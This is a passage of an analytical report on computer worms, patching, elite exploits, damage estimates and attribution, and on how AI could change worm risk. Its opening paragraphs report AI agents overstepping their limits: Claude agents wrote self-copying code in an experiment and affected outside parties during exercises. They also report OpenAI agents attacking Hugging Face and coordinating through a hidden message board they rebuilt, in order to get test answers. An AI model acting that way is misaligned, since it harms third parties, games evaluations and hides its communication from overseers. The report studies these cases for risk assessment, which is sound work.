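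Anthropic does not report that any of the code left the test machines. But test environments sometimes fail to contain what runs in them. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude had Internet access during cybersecurity exercises and affected outside parties. OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board and rebuilt it after OpenAI unknowingly deleted it. Their goal was to get the answers to the test they were taking, which was no more ambitious than moving a program to Rust. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for that evaluation and was using models with weakened refusals, so the case does not show what its released products would do.

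Every group in Anthropic's experiment consisted of three copies of the same model, which may have made the conflict worse because identical models often make the same choice in the same situation. In another of the team's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a third, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, and each began requesting access up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. As with the Morris worm, many copies following the same rule caused the overload, and none of them needed to be hostile.

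If one copy of a model interprets interference as an attack, the other two will probably do the same. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that developers underestimate this kind of shared failure. But similarity might also have helped the Mythos 5 agents agree on a truce. Anthropic tested only Claude models and expects agents in the outside world to vary more in their behavior, so it is unclear whether a mixed group would fight more or less.

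### A means to an ordinary task

Kevin Surace of the security firm Token, also quoted by TechRadar, says the lesson is not that AI "suddenly became evil." Anderson likewise presents the experiment as a case of overeagerness, in which agents go too far when pursuing the tasks people give them. The published reasoning fits that explanation better than it fits a hidden plan.

Morris, NotPetya's creators and the FakeCorp researchers all set out to make a worm, whereas Anthropic's agents only had to translate a program, a job that would be finished within hours. They produced self-copying code because other agents were interfering with that work. An agent in this position has a reason to make its code hard to remove while the dispute lasts, but its task gives it no reason to make the code stop afterward.

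## What limits a worm: usable flaws and unpatched machines

The self-copying code in Anthropic's experiment had at most four machines to infect. A worm with worldwide effects needs a flaw it can use without help and many machines that still have that flaw. All five worms below struck after the vendor had released a patch. The count for Code Red starts on the day eEye published the flaw.

| Worm | Machines it could infect | Machines infected | Share infected | Days from patch to release |
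|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 19, 2001 | About 360,000 | About 360,000 | Nearly all | 31 (from publication) |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 to 100,000 | At least 75,000 | More than 90 percent | About 185 |
| Witty, 2004 | About 12,000 | About 12,000 | Nearly all | About 1 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to 400 million | About 230,000 | Less than 0.1 percent | 59 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unknown | About 670,000 | Unknown | 105 |

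The infection count for NotPetya comes from Halstead and Righetti and is uncertain. It is far higher than Microsoft's count of fewer than 20,000, which was certainly too low.

Code Red, Slammer and Witty infected nearly every machine they could, whether the patch had been available for a day or six months. WannaCry did not, because many of its 400 million possible targets had the patch or were behind firewalls, and Marcus Hutchins registered its kill-switch address after seven hours.

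### A patch protects the machines that have it

If 90 percent of Slammer's victims had installed Microsoft's patch in time, it would have protected 67,500 of the 75,000 machines and left the worm 7,500 targets. Because the worm guessed addresses at random, K, the infection rate per copy, would also have fallen to a tenth, and the doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 85. Slammer would still have infected 90 percent of the remaining machines in about 23 minutes, which would have given their owners about 20 extra minutes.

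Patching by some owners protects the others only if it slows a worm enough that people can clean machines faster than it infects new ones. If administrators take three hours on average to clean an infected machine, the worm dies out once each copy infects fewer than one new machine in that time. To slow Slammer that much, owners would have had to patch about 99.9 percent of the machines it infected. WannaCry's infections doubled every 1.2 hours, so patching about two-fifths of the machines still open to it would have been enough. Both figures assume that each copy's infection rate falls in proportion to the number of unpatched machines. The WannaCry figure is too low if the worm spread faster than that in its first hours.

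Owners leave machines unpatched for many reasons. The engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not know a patch existed, and NHS Digital could not make England's hospitals install patches.

Halstead and Righetti cite research from 2008 to 2014 in which it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Depending on the program, it took 15 to 268 days to reach half of users and 129 to 799 days to reach 90 percent. Owners have become faster at patching since. In 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, owners patched 80 percent of installations within 10 days and more than 92 percent within 23. Microsoft said the same year that 80 to 90 percent of Windows patches were in place after a month. Halstead and Righetti found little recent data on other programs, but they think it plausible that 90 percent of installations of widely used software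 get a patch within two weeks to three months.

The next table applies an old and a new patching pace to the delays before Witty, WannaCry, NotPetya and Slammer, under the assumption that owners install patches at a constant rate.

| Days from patch to release | Still unpatched if half install within 100 days | Still unpatched if 90 percent install within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Witty) | 99 percent | 93 percent |
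| 59 (WannaCry) | 66 percent | 1 percent |
| 105 (NotPetya) | 48 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| 185 (Slammer) | 28 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |

At the newer pace, a worm released two months after the patch would find about 1 percent of machines still vulnerable, while one released the next day would find nearly all of them vulnerable. These estimates assume a constant patching rate, which understates how many machines stay unpatched. If owners of Exchange servers had kept patching at the pace of the first 10 days, about 2.5 percent of servers would have lacked the patch after 23 days, but the actual figure was just under 8 percent. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to get into patched machines, so the table understates what it could reach.

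### Fewer major worms after 2005

Johansmeyer's list of the 21 costliest cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023 includes 17 worms. Halstead and Righetti sorted the worms by date, power of the exploit, and whether they damaged data.

| Period | Major worms | Used an "elite" exploit | Damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 2005–2008 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
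| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the damage estimates behind the list are unreliable, but Halstead and Righetti still believe the decline is real. They know of no reason why exaggeration should have become rarer, and there is separate evidence that many early worms reached huge numbers of machines. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000 that corrupted documents, infected about 50 million.

Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security. Most of the early worms arrived by email. Microsoft introduced a spam filter in 2003, and by 2004 it was catching more than 90 percent of unwanted messages. In 2003 the company also began to release patches on a regular schedule, and said it was doing so because of worms. When it changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 percent to 90 percent. Malicious software also took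 more work to write. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks. Calleja and colleagues, whom they cite, estimated that an average malicious program took about one person-month in 2000 and about ten in 2018.

### Elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti argue that attackers today mainly lack what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit needs no action by the user, runs the attacker's code remotely, gives that code at least an administrator's privileges and works on more than ten million systems. The first two properties let a worm spread by itself. High privileges let it destroy more, including backups, and help it move through a local network. EternalBlue met all four conditions, but Slammer's exploit didn't because too few machines ran the database program it attacked.

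For worms that damage data and do more than $1 billion of harm, Halstead and Righetti think an elite exploit is substantially harder to produce than all the other parts combined.

Their main evidence comes from 2017. After eight years without a major worm, two appeared within eleven weeks of the leak of EternalBlue. On February 9, security researchers had found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread. By May 12 its creators had added EternalBlue, and it spread around the world in hours. Comparing the two versions is more persuasive than the dates alone, because the same group already had most of a worm before it had a way to spread it.

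Prices also suggest that exploits are much harder to produce than payloads. Payloads comparable to those of WannaCry and NotPetya now sell for about $1,000, while brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit. The survey that accompanied the report put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If they could write elite exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

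Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to search Google's database of zero-day exploits that attackers had used. They counted about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Nobody outside the project has checked that analysis, and the database can include only exploits that someone has detected.

Alternatively, Russia, and less probably North Korea, may already have had elite exploits but reserved them for spying, since using one in a worm reveals it to defenders. In that case, the leak mattered because EternalBlue was public and Microsoft had patched it, so they lost little by using it. Halstead and Righetti can't say which explanation is right, but either way, such exploits are scarce even for states.

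Their labor estimates suggest a smaller gap than the prices do. They assume that one to five people worked on EternalBlue for a year, or 12 to 60 person-months, and that WannaCry's own development took 3 to 25. The middle assumptions are 36 and 12, a factor of three, and the ranges overlap. All the head counts are guesses, and an NSA specialist's time is scarcer than an ordinary programmer's.

### What the leaked exploit did not supply

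From April 14, 2017, anyone could download EternalBlue. Lone hackers far outnumber states, and some of them would surely have liked to release a destructive worm, yet both worms that used it to do serious damage came from states. Even though state hackers wrote WannaCry, it was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti accept this as evidence that writing the rest of a worm takes real skill, at least for someone who has to finish before most owners install the patch.

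EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak, complicates the point. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but carried no destructive payload. Its author shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody has established who wrote it or whether several people were involved. If one person wrote it, that person was able to build the spreading part of a worm in about a month and chose not to add a payload that costs $1,000.

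The survey asked about the two tasks separately. Each cell below gives the median estimates from the authors, experts and forecasters, in that order, of the chance that such an actor could do the task with a year's effort.

| Actor | Write an elite exploit | Build the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| One professional hacker | 0.1, 0 and 0.5 percent | 8, 0 and 7 percent |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6, 1 and 25 percent | 33, 5 and 50 percent |
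| State team of 100 | 33, 27 and 70 percent | 100, 55 and 95 percent |
| State team of 1,000 | 95, 94 and 95 percent | 100, 98 and 99 percent |

In nearly every pair of figures, the exploit is the harder task. But the median expert gave a lone professional almost no chance of building the rest of the worm, even if they already had the exploit. If that is right, an AI system that could only write exploits would not enable lone hackers to build a destructive worm. Halstead and Righetti reply that a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at the remaining programming too. That seems likely, since this work is closer to ordinary software development.

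### The risk model and the survey

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i they multiply the chance that it is able to launch a data-damaging worm in a given year by the chance that at least one member would be willing, which gives p_i. If D is the damage from one attack, then

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] · D

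The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the five chances instead would count years with several attackers more than once.

Multiplying the paper's median estimates for each class of attacker (the chance of writing the exploit, the chance of building the rest of the worm, and the willingness to attack) gives a total chance of an attack of about 4 percent a year, nearly all of it from states. If AI raised a lone professional's chance of writing an elite exploit to 25 percent and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 6 percent. If AI also made the rest of the worm easy for that hacker to build, the total would rise to about 25 percent. With damage of $10 billion per attack, the expected cost would rise from $0.4 billion a year to $0.6 billion in the first case and $2.5 billion in the second. Most of the added risk in this simplified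 calculation therefore depends on AI's help with the ordinary programming.

Like the model, the calculation treats all members of a class as equally able. Taken literally, a scenario in which a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits gives 2,500 to 25,000 people who can, and one of them who could also do the rest would be enough. The true increase could then be much larger. Halstead and Righetti say they might, in retrospect, have preferred a separate term for the number of actors.

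The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, who are people with top scores in forecasting tournaments. The second, in December and January, included 4 experts and 13 superforecasters. Respondents compared a world without further progress in AI with one in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The default assumption was an open-weight model with no safeguards.

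In that scenario, the median estimated chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damages for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model's estimate of the increase was between about $1 billion and $10 billion a year, counting only the first major attack.

These numbers are rough. The experts were people the authors could easily reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. No one will ever score the answers, because most of the questions were about a hypothetical study. The authors, experts and forecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but the experts and forecasters had all read the same 16-page summary by the authors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

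Respondents also judged two ways of reducing the risk. Developers could keep the model on their own servers, with refusals and protection against attempts to bypass them. Or they could give vetted defenders four months with the unrestricted model before releasing its weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either option would be less risky than immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the later open release would cancel most of the benefit. Four months would cover the time it usually takes to install a patch, but only if defenders found the flaws and wrote the patches in the first few weeks.

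The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti think both forecasts now look conservative. When they wrote, they did not count the level as reached, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

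### Worms that need no elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti model only worms that cannot rework their own code after release. They say a worm could get around the bottleneck by combining many weaker exploits, relying on some action by users, or changing its methods as it goes. They warn that AI might make such worms possible before it can write elite exploits.

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested on FakeCorp could use many kinds of weakness, so it could spread widely even if each kind was rare. Suppose a network has 30 kinds of weakness, each present on 2 percent of machines independently of the others. A worm that can use only one kind can infect 2 percent of the machines, and patching that weakness everywhere reduces the figure to zero. A worm that can use all 30 can infect 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent, and removing one weakness everywhere lowers that only to 44 percent. In real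 companies, weaknesses tend to occur together on the same neglected machines, so the total would be lower, but patching one flaw would still make little difference.

Such a worm spreads more slowly, and on FakeCorp it infected only about three machines a day. A repeat of WannaCry, in which one program infects hundreds of thousands of machines within a day, probably still requires an elite exploit, but a slower worm inside poorly maintained networks does not. Shai-Hulud, which falls outside Johansmeyer's period, did not need one either, because it used stolen credentials. Testing AI models only for their ability to write elite exploits would therefore miss part of the danger.

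If an AI-driven worm can also use newly published flaws within days, as Guan and colleagues expect, it will often reach machines before they are patched. At the faster installation rate used above, 58 percent of machines would still be unpatched after a week.

### AI that finds flaws for defenders

Defenders can use the same models. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find weaknesses and patch them. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help both sides find flaws faster, and to help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches faster. They think AI can do less to speed up the installation of patches, so they expect a more capable model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release. Over a longer period, developers can use AI to remove flaws before they sell a program, which could favor defenders as new software replaces old, though Halstead and Righetti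 leave the long-term balance open.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 percent of websites, provided an early test in October 2026. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. An audit had flagged one of them in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the small security team could not agree on a fix because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. Nobody knew how to run code through the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

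AI has changed exploit development. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team called Calif built working exploits with some help from AI, and that AI companies produced the review that alarmed PHP's maintainers in August. Halstead and Righetti count exploit development as a gain for attackers, but in this case it also helped defenders, because a working exploit ended the argument over whether the flaw was dangerous.

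The maintainers arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes first. Details leaked before the planned announcement, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), and the patches came out on October 21. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told every user to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

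Some attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw before it was patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and says that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. Measured as in the table of worms, the delay from patch to attack was minus four days. Earlier in the year, attackers exploited a flaw in the programming tool Marimo within 10 hours of its disclosure. Both delays are shorter than Witty's one day, though two prominent cases can't establish a typical delay.

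Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws did not lead to mass break-ins. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that a researcher's decoy servers recorded several successful attacks over the following weekend. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on October 26 that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Unit 42 withdrew a report that had connected the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also found no wave of attacks.

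Whittaker credits the early distribution of patches, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass attacks, because the emergency response may have prevented them.

It is also unclear how useful the flaws would have been to a worm. They needed no action by users and existed on an enormous number of servers. But Arghire (2026) writes in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that similar flaws would give an attacker only the privileges of the PHP process, which are normally well below an administrator's. If the same was true of the October flaws, they did not meet GovAI's definition, though such access could still be enough to damage a website's own files.

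The October patches were incomplete. On November 19 the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, and one of those fixes completed an earlier repair of PHP2Shell. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. An owner who had patched promptly in October had to patch again within a month. Whittaker notes that PHP's maintainers are receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same.

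Installation was slow for familiar reasons. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that large organizations were patching immediately, and that small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most. PHP is also built into other companies' products, whose owners may not know it is there. Five days after the release, Cisco and Oracle were still updating their lists of affected products.

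## What was restored and what was lost for good

The supply of flaws and unpatched machines limits how far a worm spreads, but it doesn't limit how much of the harm victims can undo. Most major worms mainly caused disruption. Halstead and Righetti count only four attacks that damaged data among the 17 on Johansmeyer's list of the costliest cyberattacks. The table compares six outbreaks.

| Worm | Time to restore service | Data destroyed | Secrets exposed | Known deaths |
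|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 6 days for most machines, over 3 weeks at a few sites | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Slammer, 2003 | Hours to about 2 days for most services | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Witty, 2004 | Unknown | Parts of the disks of up to 12,000 machines | None reported | None reported |
| WannaCry, 2017 | At least 4 days at the worst-hit English hospitals | Files on a few hundred thousand machines, some later recovered | None reported | None reported |
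| NotPetya, 2017 | 10 days to 2 months at Maersk, up to 5 months at TNT | Disks on perhaps hundreds of thousands of machines | Passwords, which the worm used to spread | None reported |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | About a day to clear npm, 5 weeks until new leaks nearly stopped | Some home directories, number unknown | At least thousands of critical secrets | None reported |

The last column is the least certain. Only for WannaCry did researchers compare death rates, and they could not rule out a small rise.

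### What a victim can get back

Lost service is the easiest damage to reverse. A restart was enough after Slammer, while Maersk had to reinstall nearly everything, but every organization whose recovery is on record got its systems working again. Recovery time depended on having clean copies of the software and enough people to install them.

A clean copy can be hard to identify. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases from the incident response firm Sygnia in which companies had published infected packages and also used them internally. A rebuilt system could start the infection again elsewhere when it came back online. Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole production process from trusted sources, because deleting the infected package is not enough.

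Nobody gets back the lost time and money, although an insurer or a customer may bear part of the cost. A hospital can rebook a canceled appointment, but the patient still waits longer.

Lost data can be restored only from a copy the worm could not reach. The largest permanent loss of this kind was probably in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti cite a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya wiped 10 percent of the country's computers and that half of those were unrecoverable. Half of the 500,000 Ukrainian infections they report would be about 250,000 computers. Both figures are weak, because the infection count comes from one anonymous expert and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called the damage estimates "rather arbitrary calculations." It is also unclear whether "unrecoverable" referred to the machines or to the data on them.

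Owners can replace stolen passwords and access tokens, unlike private source code or personal records, but they have to know which ones the worm took. They have more to check now that the Shai-Hulud worm searches 469 places on a machine, including the settings of cloud services and AI tools (The Hacker News, *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means*, 2026).

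Death and lasting injury can't be undone, so the only protection is to keep care going during the outage. English hospitals managed this in 2017 by using paper notes and sending some emergency patients elsewhere. NotPetya hit hospitals too. Associated Press' *US drugmaker, health care system hit by cyberattack* (2017) reported an American case on the day of the attack, and Halstead and Righetti note that the worm encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals. Diverting patients works only while nearby hospitals have working systems and free beds. None of the six outbreaks disabled every hospital in a region at once, but a worm that did would remove that option.

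### How much was luck

Maersk's recovery depended on a power cut in Ghana that had taken one of about 150 copies of its directory offline. If each server is offline for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy is offline when a worm strikes is

1 − (1 − p)^150

If each server is down 0.1 percent of the time, about nine hours a year, the chance that at least one is down at a given moment is 14 percent. If each is down 1 percent of the time, the chance is 78 percent. Maersk may therefore have been very lucky or only moderately so, and more reliable servers would have made its escape less likely. It would not have needed luck if it had deliberately kept a copy offline.

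Programming errors and design choices by the worms' authors also limited the losses. Examples are WannaCry's kill switch, Slammer's lack of a payload and Shai-Hulud's failure to save cloud secrets. The mostly reversible harm so far is therefore weak evidence of what a competent and destructive author could do. Halstead and Righetti warn that AI could make coding errors in worms rarer and could also help people who want to cause as much damage as possible.

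### Code that nobody can recall

Nobody can collect every copy of a worm that has spread across the Internet. Owners can clean their infected machines, but many never do.

The longest series of measurements is for Conficker, a 2008 Windows worm that used a flaw Microsoft had patched the month before the worm appeared. In October 2009, eWeek reported more than 7 million infected Internet addresses. By then defenders had set up a sinkhole, a server that receives the messages infected machines send to their controllers. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* used the sinkhole's records to show that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkhole began operating, although the attackers had long abandoned the worm. If addresses and machines are roughly comparable, the number of infections halved about every two years.

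CyberScoop gives a higher figure for 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted 2,564,618 infections. That total covers most or all of a year and may include the same machine several times, so it doesn't show that Conficker was growing again. Conficker doesn't destroy or steal data, which may be one reason so many owners never noticed it.

WannaCry has lasted too. About 18 months after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic saw 220,648 IP addresses in 184 countries contact the kill-switch domain in a single day, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. A copy that started during an Internet outage could still encrypt files because it couldn't reach that domain.

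Other copies of WannaCry bypassed the kill switch. In three months of late 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts by infected computers to spread WannaCry to its customers. Nearly all the variants the firm found could still spread but could no longer encrypt anything, so most of this activity was a nuisance.

WannaCry was still circulating in 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that ransomware attacked 71,860 Kaspersky users between April and June. WannaCry accounted for 7.14 percent of them, or about 5,100 users, more than any other ransomware family that Kaspersky identified by name. That was up from 5.87 percent the quarter before, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. These figures cover only attacks that Kaspersky's software detected, so they don't measure how many unprotected machines have the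 worm.

Worms survive this long partly because owners neglect old machines, which they could patch or scrap. Publishing an exploit is harder to reverse. Three worms used EternalBlue within about ten weeks of its leak. A published exploit becomes less useful each year as owners patch more machines, but the method stays public and works on any machine that lacks the patch.

Shai-Hulud's code has had a similar history since copycats took it up in May 2026, and no patch can block it. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* calls the August worm a Shai-Hulud variant and gives a higher package count than earlier reports. Woollacott reports that the payload that got past npm's scanning in September had reappeared after a 111-day gap. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during the year.

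People reuse destructive code as well. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026) describes GigaWiper, which combines three ways of wrecking a Windows machine. One of them, like NotPetya, is disguised as ransomware but encrypts files with a key that can't be recovered. An attacker has to break in before installing GigaWiper, so it isn't a worm, but its payload shows that attackers still use NotPetya's approach.

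### How much worse it could be

Researchers have tried several times to estimate the damage from a worm whose author made no mistakes. In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a worm that attacked widely used parts of Windows and carried a highly destructive payload would do about $50 billion or more in damage to the United States. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004) gives their range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

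Donelan, writing to a mailing list for network operators, suspected that the $52 billion estimate was too high. Some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, so companies might have budgeted for much of the work. Another operator replied that a repair team can replace one broken computer in minutes, but if 50 million failed in one morning, there would not be enough spares. The reply is convincing for the first days of an outbreak, but Donelan's point is stronger afterward, when the remaining work is routine reinstallation. Divided among 50 million computers, $52 billion is about $1,000 each, which does not seem high for a destroyed office computer and the work lost with it.

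CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) estimates the worldwide cost of a hypothetical computer worm. CyRiM is a research project in Singapore whose founding members include the insurance market Lloyd's. In the scenario, an employee opens an infected email attachment, and the worm encrypts computers across the company's network, then mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The cost ranges from $85 billion in the mildest version to $193 billion in the most severe, including $46 billion to $89 billion in the United States. Insurers would pay 9 to 14 percent of the total. *Bashe attack* describes the scenario as a stress test for insurers, not a prediction.

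Lost output makes up most of the cost. Halstead and Righetti report that in the mildest version, lost productivity and consumption come to $50 billion, knock-on losses at other companies to $26 billion, cleaning the machines to $8 billion, and ransoms to only $1 billion. CyRiM does not fully explain how it estimated the length of the interruptions or the knock-on losses, the figures that most affect the total.

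In the most severe version of the scenario, the worm also wipes data and deletes backups, but the cost per company hardly changes. The middle version costs $159 billion across 501,000 companies, or about $317,000 each. The most severe costs $193 billion across 613,000, or about $315,000 each. Unless the added companies are much smaller than the rest, these estimates include almost nothing for permanent loss of data. They are therefore more useful for estimating the cost of worldwide disruption than the cost of irreversible harm.

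Halstead and Righetti estimate that modified versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. They reached this figure by comparing CyRiM's scenario with three rough calculations of their own.

| Method | Machines affected | Cost per machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry with no kill switch and no patches, 8 more hours | 24 million | About $8,700 | $210 billion |
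| The same, 13 more hours | 444 million | About $8,700 | $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya's reported cost to Ukraine (0.5 percent of GDP), applied to the world | Not estimated | Not estimated | $408 billion |
| NotPetya's reported destruction in Ukraine (5 percent of computers), applied to the world | 100 million | $500 | $25 billion |
| CyRiM, mildest version | 30 million | $2,800 | $85 billion |
| CyRiM, most severe version | About 73 million | $2,600 | $193 billion |

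The $25 billion figure appears to be an arithmetic error, since replacing 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Even the corrected figure leaves out all lost business.

The WannaCry calculation assumes that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours, so its last step gives a total higher than the 400 million machines the worm could attack. Replacing constant doubling with the growth equation gives a total of about 200 million after 13 more hours. The total after 8 hours is 22 million, almost the same as in the table. The limited number of targets therefore matters only late in the outbreak, and the result depends much more on whether people respond in the first eight hours.

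It also assumes that no machine had the patch. Kryptos Logic's records suggest that WannaCry without its kill switch would have caused a smaller outbreak. The worm reached another 2 to 3 million machines after the halt, and encrypting them would have caused $17 billion to $26 billion in damage, at $8,700 each. That figure is probably too low, because most of the halted copies could not infect other machines.

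Halstead and Righetti give two main reasons to distrust the largest totals. Owners would disconnect and patch machines as the outbreak went on, and damage would not rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to close once a tenth of its computers are infected, so infecting the other nine-tenths adds much less to the cost. Cleaning methods developed for the first machines also work on the rest.

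CyRiM's totals could also be too low. Its worm needs somebody to open an email, whereas WannaCry needed no help from users. CyRiM also assumes that the worm infects 10 to 20 percent of the computers in most affected companies, but NotPetya infected 90 percent of those at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry reportedly infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. A worm's author could also delay the payload until the worm had spread widely, which would give defenders less warning.

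The number of machines in CyRiM's scenario is unclear. Halstead and Righetti assign the figure of 30 million to the mildest version and infer 73 million for the most severe. *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Lloyd's summary, gives 30 million alongside the $193 billion total. If 30 million is the right figure for the most severe version, the cost per machine is about $6,400, rather than the $2,600 implied by 73 million.

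Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern monitoring software can detect a worm by its behavior even when the exploit is new. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the worst cases for 2017 as close to the most a worm could do today, and use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a future attack. They took the upper figure from CyRiM's scenario, so it is not an independent check on that scenario.

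## Whether the threat of being caught could prevent a release

Patches and backups limit a worm's effects after its release, but the threat of punishment has to deter people from releasing it at all. Of the people behind the five worms below, only Robert Morris has stood trial.

| Worm | Time to spread | Time until someone publicly named a culprit | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 12 hours | 3 days | Convicted, sentenced after 18 months |
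| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | Never | None |
| Witty, 2004 | 45 minutes | 14 months for a machine, never for a person | No known charges |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 7 hours, until halted | 7 months (US government) | Charges after 16 months, no trial |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 7 minutes for most of Maersk | Nearly 8 months (US and UK governments) | Charges after more than 3 years, no trial |

Even in the Morris case, identifying the author took about six times as long as the worm took to spread. For WannaCry, it took about 760 times as long. An investigation therefore cannot stop a fast worm, although the prospect of being investigated might discourage the next author.

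### From Morris to the Russian officers

The *New York Times* named Morris after a friend of his phoned the paper anonymously and let slip Morris's initials. A jury convicted him, and the court gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage, not only that he meant to access the computers. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. The court's reading makes the law a better deterrent, because someone who expects a worm to be harmless, as Morris did, has no reason to fear a law that punishes only intended damage.

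Nobody has identified Slammer's author. Weafer, a security specialist quoted in eWeek's *Conficker*, says a conventional attacker has a fairly direct connection to the victim, but a worm's author may never communicate with the worm again after releasing it.

Witty's author left more evidence. Abhishek Kumar, a student at Georgia Tech, worked with Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver to reconstruct how each infected machine had chosen its targets. The worm's "random" numbers came from a formula in which each number determined the next, so the researchers could work out the whole sequence from a few captured packets. One machine's packets did not fit because it was running a different program, apparently the one that had launched the worm. According to eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* (2005), the machine used a European Internet provider, and the researchers gave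 its address to law enforcement.

That trace was possible because the worm's author mistakenly left the launching program running, and it led only to a computer, which the author could have broken into from somewhere else. The researchers also suspected an insider at ISS, the firm whose products Witty attacked. One clue was that the worm had infected 135 machines at one US military site early in the outbreak, which suggested that the author knew what software they ran. ISS declined to comment. If Errata Security is right that military sensors picked up the worm by chance, the 135 machines are not evidence of an insider.

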